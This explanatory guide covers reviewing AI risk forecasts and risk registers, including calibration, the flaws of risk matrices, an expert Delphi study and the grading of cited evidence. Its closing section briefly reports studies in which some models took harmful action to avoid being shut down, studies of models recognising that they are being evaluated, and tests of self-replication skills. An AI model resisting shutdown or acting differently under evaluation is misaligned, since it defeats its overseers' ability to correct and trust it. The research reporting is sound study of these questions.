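# Reviewing and validating AI risk forecasts and risk registers

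## What a risk forecast and a risk register claim, and what review can test

Companies that build AI systems, organisations that use them and governments that regulate them keep most of their written judgments of what could go wrong in risk forecasts and risk registers. A *risk forecast* states the probability, or a range of probabilities, that a defined harm or precursor event will happen by a given date. A precursor is an earlier event that makes the harm more likely, such as the theft of a dangerous model. A *risk register* is a maintained list of risks, usually with a description, likelihood, severity, owner and treatment for each. An *entry* is one risk in a register, together with every claim the register makes about it.

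People use AI risk forecasts and risk registers to decide whether to release a model, which safeguard to fund first, or whether a regulator should step in. Some laws now require large developers to assess such risks. *Review* means examining a document's claims and the grounds for them. *Validation* is the part of review that checks whether a forecast, register or model is good enough for the decision it has to support. In most fields, validators compare predictions with outcomes. Most of the worst harms in AI risk documents have never occurred, so reviewers often have to work without that comparison.

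### One forecast and one register row

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts and others that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 1% if it is slow. Rapid progress means AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, while slow progress means AI that remains a capable assistant. Both numbers are conditional forecasts, which apply only if AI progresses at the stated pace. Quoting "5% by 2050" without that condition changes the claim.

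The register row below looks different. Its risk and score come from an illustrative register in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). The other cells are invented and use the scales in the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which the UK government wrote for its own departments.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Owner | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
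| A state steals the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model run) and uses it without restriction | 3, "possible" (20–50%) | 5, "catastrophic" | 15 | Head of security | Keep weights on isolated servers; two people must approve any copy |

The score is likelihood times severity, each rated from 1 to 5. A score of 15 can mean a possible catastrophe (3 × 5) or an almost certain event of moderate size (5 × 3), and those call for different responses. The register in the audit paper has columns for the rating, its trend and the date of the last assessment, but no separate columns for likelihood and severity, and none for an owner or a treatment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists owners and mitigation plans among the things a register contains. Because registers vary, a reviewer should first check which claims a given register makes.

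### Five claims in one row

The specimen row contains at least five claims: that the hazard exists, that a causal path leads from it to harm, that the harm is as likely as stated, that it is as severe as stated, and that the treatment works. Evidence for one claim may not support another.

The claim that a hazard exists is usually the easiest to support, since a documented case or a convincing demonstration is enough. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which sets out a register for agentic AI (systems that take actions through tools as well as producing text), suggests keeping only those risks that academic research or industry case studies support. This is a sensible way to filter out fanciful entries, but it only helps a reviewer establish that a hazard exists. A single documented theft of model weights, for example, shows that theft can happen but gives almost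 no evidence of how often it does.

The causal path needs evidence at every step. Thieves must get in, copy the weights, find enough computing power to run the model, and then use it to do something harmful that they could not have done otherwise. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's capabilities are sources of risk, not risks in themselves, because harm also depends on who uses the model and how well their targets defend themselves. A high score on a hacking test is therefore evidence of the hazard, but most steps in the path still need evidence of their own.

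A likelihood claim needs a frequency or, if none is available, a reasoned estimate from people whose past estimates have been good. A severity claim needs evidence about consequences and a scale that writer and reader both understand. In the UK toolkit, a financial loss above £1 million is "catastrophic", while in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey the word means the death of more than a tenth of humanity. Each definition suits its purpose, but merging registers that use such different scales without converting them will make the combined severity ratings meaningless. The probability also depends on how severe an event must be to count. The median expert in the same survey gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

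Reviewers can easily overlook the remaining entry, the treatment, because it reads like a plan rather than a claim. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers in older industries know the limits of their safeguards from long operating experience, while many safeguards for advanced AI are recent and some have no sustained record in real use. If the "3" in the specimen row is the likelihood *after* the isolated servers are in place, it can be no more reliable than the evidence that isolated servers stop a state attacker.

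### Support, calibration and transparency

A reviewer can test three things about such claims. *Evidential support* is how well the cited evidence justifies the claim as worded, including its stated strength. Reviewers often record this as a rating. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will happen. *Transparency* is how well an outsider can see the claims, evidence and reasoning of the document's makers, and rework the result.

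Calibration is a property of a body of forecasts, so a reviewer cannot judge it from a single number. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, illustrate this with two imaginary organisations that both report 95% confidence that an AI system is operating safely. Judgments made at that confidence prove right about 95% of the time in one organisation and 65% of the time in the other. A reviewer can tell the two apart only by checking their forecasts against a set of resolved questions (forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known), and can use scoring rules to quantify the comparison.

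Forecasts often have some of the three properties without the others. For example, a forecaster might give a 4% chance that an AI-assisted attack blacks out a national grid by 2030, and offer no reasons. If her percentages on 300 earlier questions closely matched how often the events happened, her calibration is excellent, but a reviewer still has no evidence to weigh and no reasoning to follow.

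Suppose a developer's register gives a 70% chance that outsiders will get customer data out of its chatbot within a year. An assessor signs a confidentiality agreement, reads the test results and logs, and judges 70% reasonable on that evidence. The published register gives only the number, and of the last fifty events to which the same team gave 70%, only twenty happened. Support is good here, but transparency and calibration are poor. A badly calibrated team can produce well-supported numbers because each figure can be reasonable on the available evidence while all of them share an error that shows up only across many forecasts. The team might, for instance, forget how quickly its own engineers fix a fault once they hear of it.

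Finally, a consultancy publishes its whole spreadsheet, with every formula and source. The result depends mainly on the assumption that one in ten would-be attackers succeeds with AI help. The source for that assumption is an article that contains no data, and events to which the firm gave a 10% probability in the past have happened about a third of the time. The document should not persuade anybody, although its full transparency lets a reviewer find the unsupported assumption in an afternoon.

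### Why AI risks are hard to check

Insurers can test a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues use this comparison to show that AI risk modelling lacks such records, because the catastrophes have not occurred and nobody has documented the near misses well. They add that nobody can show a model is accurate without outcomes, yet the model is meant to help people avoid those outcomes. Disagreement can therefore persist for a long time. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), AI experts in an earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of AI-caused human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, nearly eight times the 0.38% given by superforecasters (generalists with outstanding records on resolved questions).

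The probability of a catastrophe can be estimated without a record of past catastrophes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the probability of catastrophic reactor failure by breaking it into smaller events that engineers could observe. It used fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and event trees, which work forwards from a first fault through the success or failure of each safety system. Nobody could check the final estimate directly, but it rested on data about parts such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough to have measurable failure rates. The method assumes that engineers can list the ways a system fails in advance. They mostly cannot do this for a general-purpose AI system used in open-ended settings, where the "parts" also include attackers and defenders who change their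 behaviour.

AI systems also change. Srivastava and Sah argue that evidence which would stay valid for years in older fields can go out of date in months or even weeks with AI, because developers retrain models, users adapt and new abilities turn up after testing. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* says there is "no 'final version' to validate against". A test result is therefore nearly useless for review unless it comes with a date and a model version.

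Existing records are patchy. Many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that these may over-represent events that got public attention rather than the most probable or most severe ones. Even a well-reported cyberattack may provide little evidence about AI risk, because the common trackers of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part. A low count of AI incidents is therefore weak evidence of low risk.

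Developers hold much of the best evidence. Outside assessors often see only a model's outputs, and Ziosi and colleagues cite studies in which such testing missed risks. They also describe early "external" audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. A claim may therefore be well supported by files that the reviewer has no right to open. In that case, the reviewer can honestly report only that the claim is unverified, not that it is false.

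### Experiments, incident records and expert judgment

Any risk estimate comes from some mixture of three kinds of input, which Jackson and colleagues call experimental, historical and expert. Reviewers should know which kinds an estimate uses, because each is prone to different errors.

*Experiments* include benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), attempts to break a system's safeguards, and uplift studies, which measure how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Benchmarks are good at showing that a capability exists but poor at showing how likely or damaging its use would be. They can also understate the capability if testers give the model fewer attempts or weaker tools than real users will have.

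*Incident records* have the great advantage of describing real events. But apart from the reporting problems, they seldom contain enough detail to separate the AI system's contribution from the human's. Estimating uplift also requires a comparison with attacks carried out without AI, which researchers will find harder to observe as AI becomes part of ordinary work.

*Expert judgment* fills gaps left by the other two inputs. It is slow and costly to collect, and experts have the usual cognitive biases. It also depends on the other inputs, because experts struggle to give informed numbers without data to start from. Reviewers can therefore overcount the evidence when an entry cites both a benchmark and an expert panel. If the panel had little information besides the benchmark, the two are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

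### Good enough for which decision

Weak numbers can still be useful. Suppose two models of the same cyberattack risk put the expected yearly damage at £40 million and £900 million, but in both, faster patching would halve the damage and staff training would cut it by a tenth. A company choosing which measure to buy first can use either model, but a regulator that forbids anything with expected damage above £200 million can rely on neither until someone explains the gap. Jackson and colleagues conclude more generally that nobody can judge a model's quality apart from its use. They add that many current models cover only a few scenarios, so their totals are better read as lower bounds. If the scenarios are sound, a lower bound can show that a risk is above a limit, but not that it is below one.

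The same goes for register scales. The UK toolkit's lowest likelihood band covers everything under 5%. The median expert's forecasts of 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050, both for the slow-progress case, would fall in that band. With severity 5, each would score 5, the same as an almost certain event with negligible effects. A department sorting faults in its own software loses little by this, but the scale hides the differences in probability that matter to anyone deciding how much risk of mass death to tolerate.

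Srivastava and Sah write the underlying rule as $\operatorname{Conf}(D \mid E) > \tau(D)$, meaning that decision $D$ should be taken only if the confidence that evidence $E$ warrants in it exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The threshold depends on the stakes and on which error would be worse. Conf is a judgment about the evidence, not the probability of the harm, and they compare it to the legal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The threshold has to be fixed beforehand, because otherwise it tends to be set at whatever level the available evidence meets.

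The reviewer first writes down the decision and the standard it requires. The reviewer then makes each claim definite and checks that the entries agree with one another, before grading the evidence, testing any model behind the numbers, and consulting experts where the evidence is insufficient. Next, the reviewer scores past forecasts whose outcomes are known and looks for indirect checks on the rest. After these steps, the reviewer decides which claims to publish, weaken or withhold, and publishes the result with a plan for revising it.

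## Checking that entries are definite and consistent with one another

An entry must describe something that will either happen or not happen before anyone can grade the evidence for it. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,725 risk categories from 74 published frameworks. They could not place 219 of these under any heading because the entries lacked detail or did not describe a risk. One read "Governance - Regulation", with no explanation of how regulation was a risk.

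### Making one entry checkable

A checkable entry specifies the event, the threshold it must reach, the population it affects, the date, the scenario it assumes, and who could tell whether it had happened. For example, a British bank's register might contain the row "Deepfake fraud may seriously harm customers", with the likelihood "high". (A deepfake is an AI-generated imitation of a real person's voice or face.) The reviewer and the entry's owner could rewrite the row as follows.

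1. Choose the event. "Deepfake fraud" could mean an attempt, a payment or a complaint. They choose payments: a criminal uses an AI-generated voice or face, and money leaves a customer's account as a result.
2. Set the threshold. "Seriously harm" becomes losses of at least £5 million. They also have to decide whether refunds reduce the total (here they don't) and whether many small frauds can add up to it (here they can).
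3. Name the population: personal customers of the bank's UK business. Company accounts are out.
4. Fix the dates. The payment must leave the account between 1 January and 31 December 2027, whenever the customer notices.
5. State the scenario. The bank keeps its present call-back checks and adds no others. They must also pick a baseline, because some of these criminals would have stolen money without AI. The entry counts every loss in which AI played a part, since case files do not show what would have happened otherwise.
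6. Say who decides, and from what. Investigators often cannot be sure that a voice was synthetic, so a case counts if they judged it more likely than not. The internal auditor gives the answer from the case files by 31 March 2028. If too many files lack recordings, the answer is "unresolved", not "no".

The finished entry reads:

> If the bank keeps its current call-back checks, criminals using AI-generated voices or faces will take at least £5 million in total, before refunds, from personal customers of its UK business between 1 January and 31 December 2027. The internal auditor will decide whether this happened, using the fraud team's case files, by 31 March 2028. The probability is 30%.

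The owner has to supply the 30%. The old "high" can't be reused, because whoever wrote it may have had a different event in mind. If the reviewer supplies the number, the review tests the reviewer's own forecast.

A quick way to test the wording is to give two colleagues some invented borderline cases and see whether they agree on which ones the entry covers. One case might be a fraud in which the criminal used a cloned voice to obtain a password and then made the transfer himself. If they disagree, the entry needs another draft.

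The rewrite leaves out company accounts and the distress of people whose relatives' voices criminals have cloned. The bank can keep the broad sentence as a heading and put two or three checkable entries under it. Some entries cannot be rewritten this way. "Loss of a shared sense of reality", for example, has no obvious date, and nobody has the job of recording it. A reviewer can attach an indicator, such as a survey result, to an entry like this, provided they mark it in the register as only an indicator. Otherwise, the accurate label is "not checkable as worded".

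Once entries are definite, a reviewer can check them against one another. The probability of losing at least £50 million cannot exceed the probability of losing at least £5 million over the same period, and the probability of an event by 2030 cannot be lower than its probability by 2027. If the bank puts the chance of reaching the threshold at 30% with its present checks and 10% with better ones, its overall figure must lie between the two. It must be exactly 20% if the bank is as likely as not to have the better checks. If the register gives 45% overall, the reviewer can tell that at least one of these figures is wrong without knowing anything about fraud.

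### Duplicates, overlaps and gaps

Reviewers should next check the list as a whole. The repository sorts published risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", and Slattery and colleagues suggest using the subdomains as a checklist. Two reviewers should separately write the matching subdomain or subdomains beside every entry and then compare notes, because sorting takes judgment. Slattery and colleagues did not have two people code every risk, and they have not tested whether outsiders would sort new risks in the same way.

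Duplicates will usually turn up within a subdomain. The reviewer has to compare definitions because names are unreliable. "Privacy" in one framework means that a model might leak sensitive training data, and in another it means freedom from government surveillance, so merging the two rows would lose a risk. Listing "data leakage" and "privacy compromise" separately, on the other hand, might count one risk twice.

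Overlaps are harder to spot when the entries sit in different subdomains. "The chatbot reveals customer records" belongs under privacy and "an attacker manipulates the chatbot with hidden instructions" belongs under security, but an attacker could use hidden instructions to make the chatbot reveal the records. If each entry lists an expected loss of £2 million and the finance director adds them up, she may count much of the same loss twice. One fix is to keep the leak as the entry and list the attack among its causes. To find overlaps, the reviewer can check whether a single incident could satisfy both entries in a pair. A register of 30 entries has 435 pairs, so it makes sense to start with the highest-scoring entries.

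Gaps in a register show up as empty subdomains. The frameworks in the repository cover an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20, so a register copied from a single framework will probably have gaps. Only 7% of frameworks mention risks from several AI systems interacting. An empty subdomain may be justified, but the owner should be able to give a one-line reason for it. Reviewers can check for gaps again with the repository's other classification, which sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intended, and whether it happened before or after deployment. Of the risks that Slattery and colleagues classified this way, about 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it. A developer with no pre-deployment entries may have overlooked, for example, the theft of an unreleased model.

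Slattery and colleagues excluded from the repository documents in languages other than English and frameworks for single sectors, so a hospital also needs a list of medical AI risks. They did not record how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact. The 1,725 entries are not all distinct risks, since they include both broad categories and their subcategories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced about 200 new categories, which came from nine added frameworks. This increase reflects a change in the literature and is not evidence of whether AI has become more dangerous.

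### Why multiplying scores misleads

Most registers rank their entries with a risk matrix, which is a grid of likelihood against severity, or by multiplying the two scores. The scores are ordinal, meaning they rank levels without fixing the distances between them. Multiplying them treats a 4 as twice as much as a 2, although the scale establishes only that a 4 is higher.

Suppose a company's impact scale rises in tenfold steps, with level 3 covering losses from $100,000 to $1 million and level 5 covering $10 million to $100 million. On its likelihood scale, level 2 means 1–10% and level 4 means 30–60%.

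| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 40% (level 4) | 4% (level 2) |
| Loss if it happens | $200,000 (level 3) | $50 million (level 5) |
| Score | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Expected loss | $80,000 | $2 million |

The register ranks A above B, although B's expected loss is 25 times as large. B would cause 250 times the loss that A would, but its impact score is only 1.67 times as high. B is a tenth as probable as A, and its likelihood score is half as high. The impact scores reflect so little of the difference in loss that B's higher impact score does not offset its lower likelihood score.

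The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made the general case against risk matrices in 2008. According to the practitioner Julian Talbot's summary, Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. It can give very different risks the same rating, and sometimes gives the smaller risk a higher one. Reviewers cannot use its categories to work out how to divide a budget among safeguards. When consequences are uncertain, nobody can assign a severity category objectively.

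Even a two-by-two matrix can put a smaller risk in a higher category. Suppose probability and loss each run from 0 to 1, with both scales split at 0.5. A risk is "low" if it falls in the bottom half of both scales, "high" if it falls in the top half of both, and "medium" otherwise. A risk with probability 0.45 and loss 0.45 rates low, with an expected loss of about 0.20, while a risk with probability 0.9 and loss 0.1 rates medium, with an expected loss of 0.09. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, shows that these ranking errors occur between a medium risk and a high or low one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a matrix from a US military safety standard ranks two environmental hazards, one of them a fuel leak, in the wrong order.

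Cox's most damaging result for AI registers is that a risk matrix can do worse than a random ranking when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. Many AI registers have roughly this shape, with daily chatbot errors at one end and catastrophes that may never happen at the other. On a five-by-five grid, such entries lie along the diagonal from 5 × 1 to 1 × 5 and score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5, so the middling risks rank highest. But if each step up in severity multiplies the harm by ten while each step down in likelihood divides the probability by only two or three, expected harm is greatest for the rare catastrophes, which tie for the lowest score.

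People who defend matrices usually defend them as screening tools, used only to pick out the entries that deserve a proper estimate. They argue that a matrix takes little effort, that a mixed group can fill one in during a meeting, and that it avoids decimal places nobody could justify. The two-by-two example gives this defence some support, because every high risk there has an expected loss of at least 0.25 and every low risk has less, so no low risk is larger than a high one. But most registers use their scores for more than screening, and this defence does not justify ranking the middle of the list, adding scores together or sharing out money in proportion to them. Even for screening, a reviewer should look more closely at every entry with the top severity rating, whatever its likelihood score.

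If an organisation wants to keep its scores, it can use tenfold steps on both scales and add the levels instead of multiplying them. This works because

$$\log_{10}(p \times L) = \log_{10} p + \log_{10} L,$$

where $p$ is the probability and $L$ the loss. If one total exceeds another by two or more, the first risk always has the larger expected loss. A difference of one can still be wrong, because each band is wide. The guarantee also fails if any band is open at the top, like the "catastrophic" band in the UK government's toolkit.

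### The MIT Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts for probabilities directly instead of multiplying scores. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on the repository's 24 subdomains using the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

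For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a harm of similar scale that is hard to quantify, such as global democratic collapse. The experts made separate estimates for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no AI-specific safeguards. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the panel's averages for the five risks with the highest mean severity.

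| Risk | Mean severity, out of 5 | Catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

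Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate for catastrophic harm was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the three shown in the table, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed at or above 5%. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and gave governments and developers of general-purpose AI most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks.

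Saeri and colleagues describe these numbers as averages of the panel's beliefs, not calibrated frequencies, and use 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, not as an objective limit. They warn that small changes to the severity scale could push individual risks across that level. The interval for false information already extends below 10%, so the count of 18 is less certain than it looks. The intervals describe uncertainty about the panel's average, not how far that average might be from the truth.

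The panel may also be biased towards concern. Its members are specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a track record, some volunteered, and each answered about their own field. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and add that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. They deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, so experts may have imagined different policies. The fall from 21.5% to 12% is therefore not an estimate of what any particular safeguard would achieve.

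The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, is worded less carefully than the study itself. It states in a heading that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes, which presents the panel's beliefs as a property of the risks. A reviewer who meets the finding second-hand should restore "experts judged".

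The six questions from the start of this section reveal a larger problem, that the experts did not all answer the same question. This is mainly because the severity scale leaves unclear whether the $100 billion must come from one event or can build up over five years. Several experts chose the second reading and divided the threshold by five. One wrote that AI financial scams already exceeded "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". A catastrophe from fraud is close to certain on that reading but remote for someone imagining a single $100 billion fraud, so an average of the two answers does not give the probability of either event.

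The experts also raised the baseline problem. One asked whether harm meant all harm involving AI or only the extra harm compared with a world without AI. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost a year's work, the loss would count as a catastrophe on the scale, even if society as a whole were better off.

Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion do not fall in any band, because "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion, for both property damage and financial loss. Saeri and colleagues explain that the catastrophic level began at $10 billion in a pilot test, but they raised it to $100 billion because some risks already did more than $10 billion of damage every year. They left "severe" unchanged and decided against a sixth level because it would burden the experts too much. Losses in this gap are quite plausible, and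 one panellist asked, "Which category should be selected if we expect financial losses between $10B and $100B?" Experts who rounded up will have raised the catastrophic figures, but nobody knows how many did.

The list also fails the overlap test. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon, which plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". They write in their supplement that the repository's taxonomy was designed to be mutually exclusive, but a footnote in their main text says its makers did not treat the risks that way, which agrees with Slattery and colleagues. Double counting also appears in the experts' comments, which cite losses from scams as a reason for expecting catastrophe under both "false information" and "fraud and scams". Some panellists saw "governance failure" and "multi-agent risks"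 mainly as things that cause or worsen the other risks on the list.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

With 18 risks above 10%, it is tempting to ask how likely the panel thought a catastrophe of any sort was. Saeri and colleagues did not ask, and they warn that the finding does not mean experts expect at least one catastrophe. The forum post that announced the study, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, gives the headline without that warning. Reviewers can still work out what the separate figures allow. For any list of events with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$,

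$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P(\text{at least one}) \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_i p_i\Big).$$

Anyone who accepts the panel's averages must therefore put the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, under business as usual, at 21.5% or more, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. Adding the probabilities gives no useful upper limit, because 18 risks at 10% each already total 180%. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be $1 - 0.9^{18}$, or about 85%. With the table's five figures and 10% for the other thirteen, it would be about 91%.

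The risks on the list are not independent, and overlap between them lowers the probability that at least one occurs. If a single bioweapon attack counts under two headings, the list contains two probabilities for one event. A shared cause, such as developers racing one another, has a similar effect because it makes catastrophes more likely to occur together.

A reviewer can put a number on how much bunching a given answer requires. The 18 probabilities add up to at least 2.2, again using the table's figures and 10% for the rest. That sum is the expected number of headings under which a catastrophe occurs, whether or not the risks are independent. So

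$$P(\text{at least one}) = \frac{\sum_i p_i}{k},$$

where $k$ is the average number of headings affected in those futures that contain any catastrophe. If $k$ is 4, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 55%. To get down to 21.5%, $k$ would have to be about 10, so that a typical future with any catastrophe in it had one under ten of the 18 headings. That seems a lot, even for a list with this much overlap. Somebody who accepts the averages but wants a combined figure near the minimum should be ready to explain it.

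Combining risk estimates that have been averaged over experts can also give a misleading total. Suppose a fifth of a panel gives each of 18 catastrophes a 50% chance, treating them as independent, and everyone else gives them zero. Each catastrophe then averages 10%. The worried fifth think at least one is almost certain and the others think it impossible, so the panel's average estimate for at least one catastrophe is 20%. Combining the 10% averages as if the risks were independent gives 85% instead, even though the worried experts did treat them as independent. Saeri and colleagues report that disagreement was greatest over the catastrophic end of the scale, so their data may have a similar problem. Asking each expert directly for the chance of at least one catastrophe avoids it.

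Much lower probabilities for much worse events can be consistent with the Delphi study's estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments with estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave 0.08% for the same date if AI progress is slow. Those figures are for the death of roughly a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people. Any such event would also pass the Delphi study's threshold of 1 million deaths, but many events could pass that threshold without killing nearly as many people, and a $100 billion loss need not kill anybody. The larger event must therefore have the lower probability, but this doesn't determine how much lower. Both sets of estimates could be right, though this doesn't show that they are. They would contradict each other if an event that includes everything the Delphi study calls catastrophic were given a lower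 probability than the study's, under the same scenario and by the same date.

### Deaths and dollars on one scale

A severity scale that puts deaths and money on the same level implies an exchange rate between them. The Delphi study's catastrophic level begins at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 a death. The rate varies within the scale, from $1 million a death where "substantial" harm starts (one death or $1 million) to $10,000 a death where "severe" harm ends (1 million deaths or $10 billion). Saeri and colleagues concede that the descriptions at each level may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in, which they placed at the same level as 1 million deaths, might belong closer to 100 million.

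Other pairings give very different rates. A project that equated 100,000 deaths with $220 billion would value a death at $2.2 million. Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. They cite a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, which implies $200 million a death. The Forecasting Research Institute's milder threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion implies $2 billion a death.

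Probably few of the people who wrote these thresholds meant to put a price on a life, and a threshold with "or" does not strictly require one. But the pairing determines which half of the threshold events are likely to cross first. Fifty deaths is far easier to reach than $100 billion, so a forecast using that threshold will mostly reflect the chance of deadly incidents. In the Delphi study, $100 billion is probably easier to reach than a million deaths, and many of the experts' comments are about money. Two documents could both report a 20% chance of catastrophe while counting almost entirely different events. The reviewer should ask for separate probabilities for deaths, financial loss and any other harm the scale includes. If the decision needs a single figure, the document should state the exchange rate it uses between these harms, so that readers who reject the rate can recalculate.

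## Grading the evidence behind each claim

Once an entry is definite, a reviewer can check what supports it. Registers often pack several claims into one sentence and put all the citations at the end. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that a citation may not adequately support the statement beside it. The reviewer therefore has to read the sources and grade each claim separately.

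### Splitting the entry and opening its sources

Suppose a register contains this sentence, followed by three citations:

> AI models now outperform virologists and enable untrained people to make viruses, so an AI-assisted biological attack is likely by 2030.

1. Split it. The sentence claims that models outperform virologists, that untrained people can make viruses with a model's help, that they could not do so as easily without it, and that somebody will probably carry out an attack by 2030.
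2. Open each source and find the passage that bears on each claim. Note who or what the researchers tested, which model they used, when, and what they compared it with. If the source is a summary, go to the original study.
3. Ask whether the passage would support the claim as worded if everything in it were correct. If it would not, narrow the claim or mark it unsupported. No amount of quality in the study can repair a mismatch at this step.
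4. Record the direction of the evidence: for the claim, against it, or unclear.
5. Grade the quality of the evidence in a separate column. Good evidence can point against a claim and poor evidence can point towards it, and a single mark from 1 to 5 cannot show which has happened.

The first citation leads to METR (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That supports "outperformed most virologists on a set of troubleshooting questions", a weaker claim than the register's. Registers often overstate their sources in this way, and titles make it easy to do so. Pan and colleagues (2025) put "self-replication with no human intervention" in the title of a study of AI systems copying themselves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose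 AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined that study and found evidence for the capability but no demonstration of the full process.

The other two citations lead to a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). One group of novices could use language models (the systems behind chatbots) and the internet, while another could use only the internet. About 5% of the first group and 7% of the second completed the main sequence of tasks. The register therefore cites a trial that found no clear benefit as evidence that models enable people to make viruses. None of the three sources provides evidence about whether anyone will attempt an attack.

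The trial also shows how several citations can rest on one dataset. A register could cite the paper by Hong and colleagues, METR's commentary by a member of the trial team, and *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the announcement by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial. All three rest on the same 153 people. A later reanalysis of the participants' conversations adds a new interpretation of the data but no new participants. Reviewers can avoid double counting by tracing every citation back to its data and counting the datasets. This also reveals discrepancies. Active Site reports that the group with models did better at 16 of 17 steps, while the paper gives 21 of 22.

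A third common mistake is to offer a benchmark score as evidence of harm, when it mainly supports the claim that a hazard exists. Someone who had seen only the o3 result would have predicted the trial's result poorly, because completing an experiment also takes a person who asks the right questions, spots wrong answers and has steady hands.

### Construct, content and external validity

When a source addresses the claim, its quality depends on what the test measured and how far the result generalizes. Uuk and colleagues use three kinds of validity from a framework by Salaudeen and colleagues (2025).

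*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. Needham and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell when someone is evaluating them. If a model saw the test questions during training, it can recognise them without understanding its situation, and it would get the same score as a model that does understand.

*Content validity* is how much of the property the test covers. To copy itself in the wild, an AI system would have to get its weights out, find computing power, set itself up there and avoid being shut down. Black and colleagues (2025) tested component skills separately. A model that has most of these skills might still fail to combine them, so separate scores leave part of the property unmeasured.

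*External validity* is how far a test finding carries over to real conditions. Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 models into invented crises in which the model faced being shut down, and some took harmful action to prevent it. But harmful action was the only way for the model to keep its goal. The result shows that models can behave this way under pressure, but it is little evidence of how often they would in an ordinary office, where they would usually have other options.

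*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) adds *internal validity*, which is whether a study's design justifies the relationship it asserts within its own setting. Reviewers need to check this for any claim that AI causes an increase in something. If keen students choose to use a chatbot and then do well, the chatbot may have contributed nothing. Random allocation avoids this problem, so the laboratory trial deserves attention despite being small.

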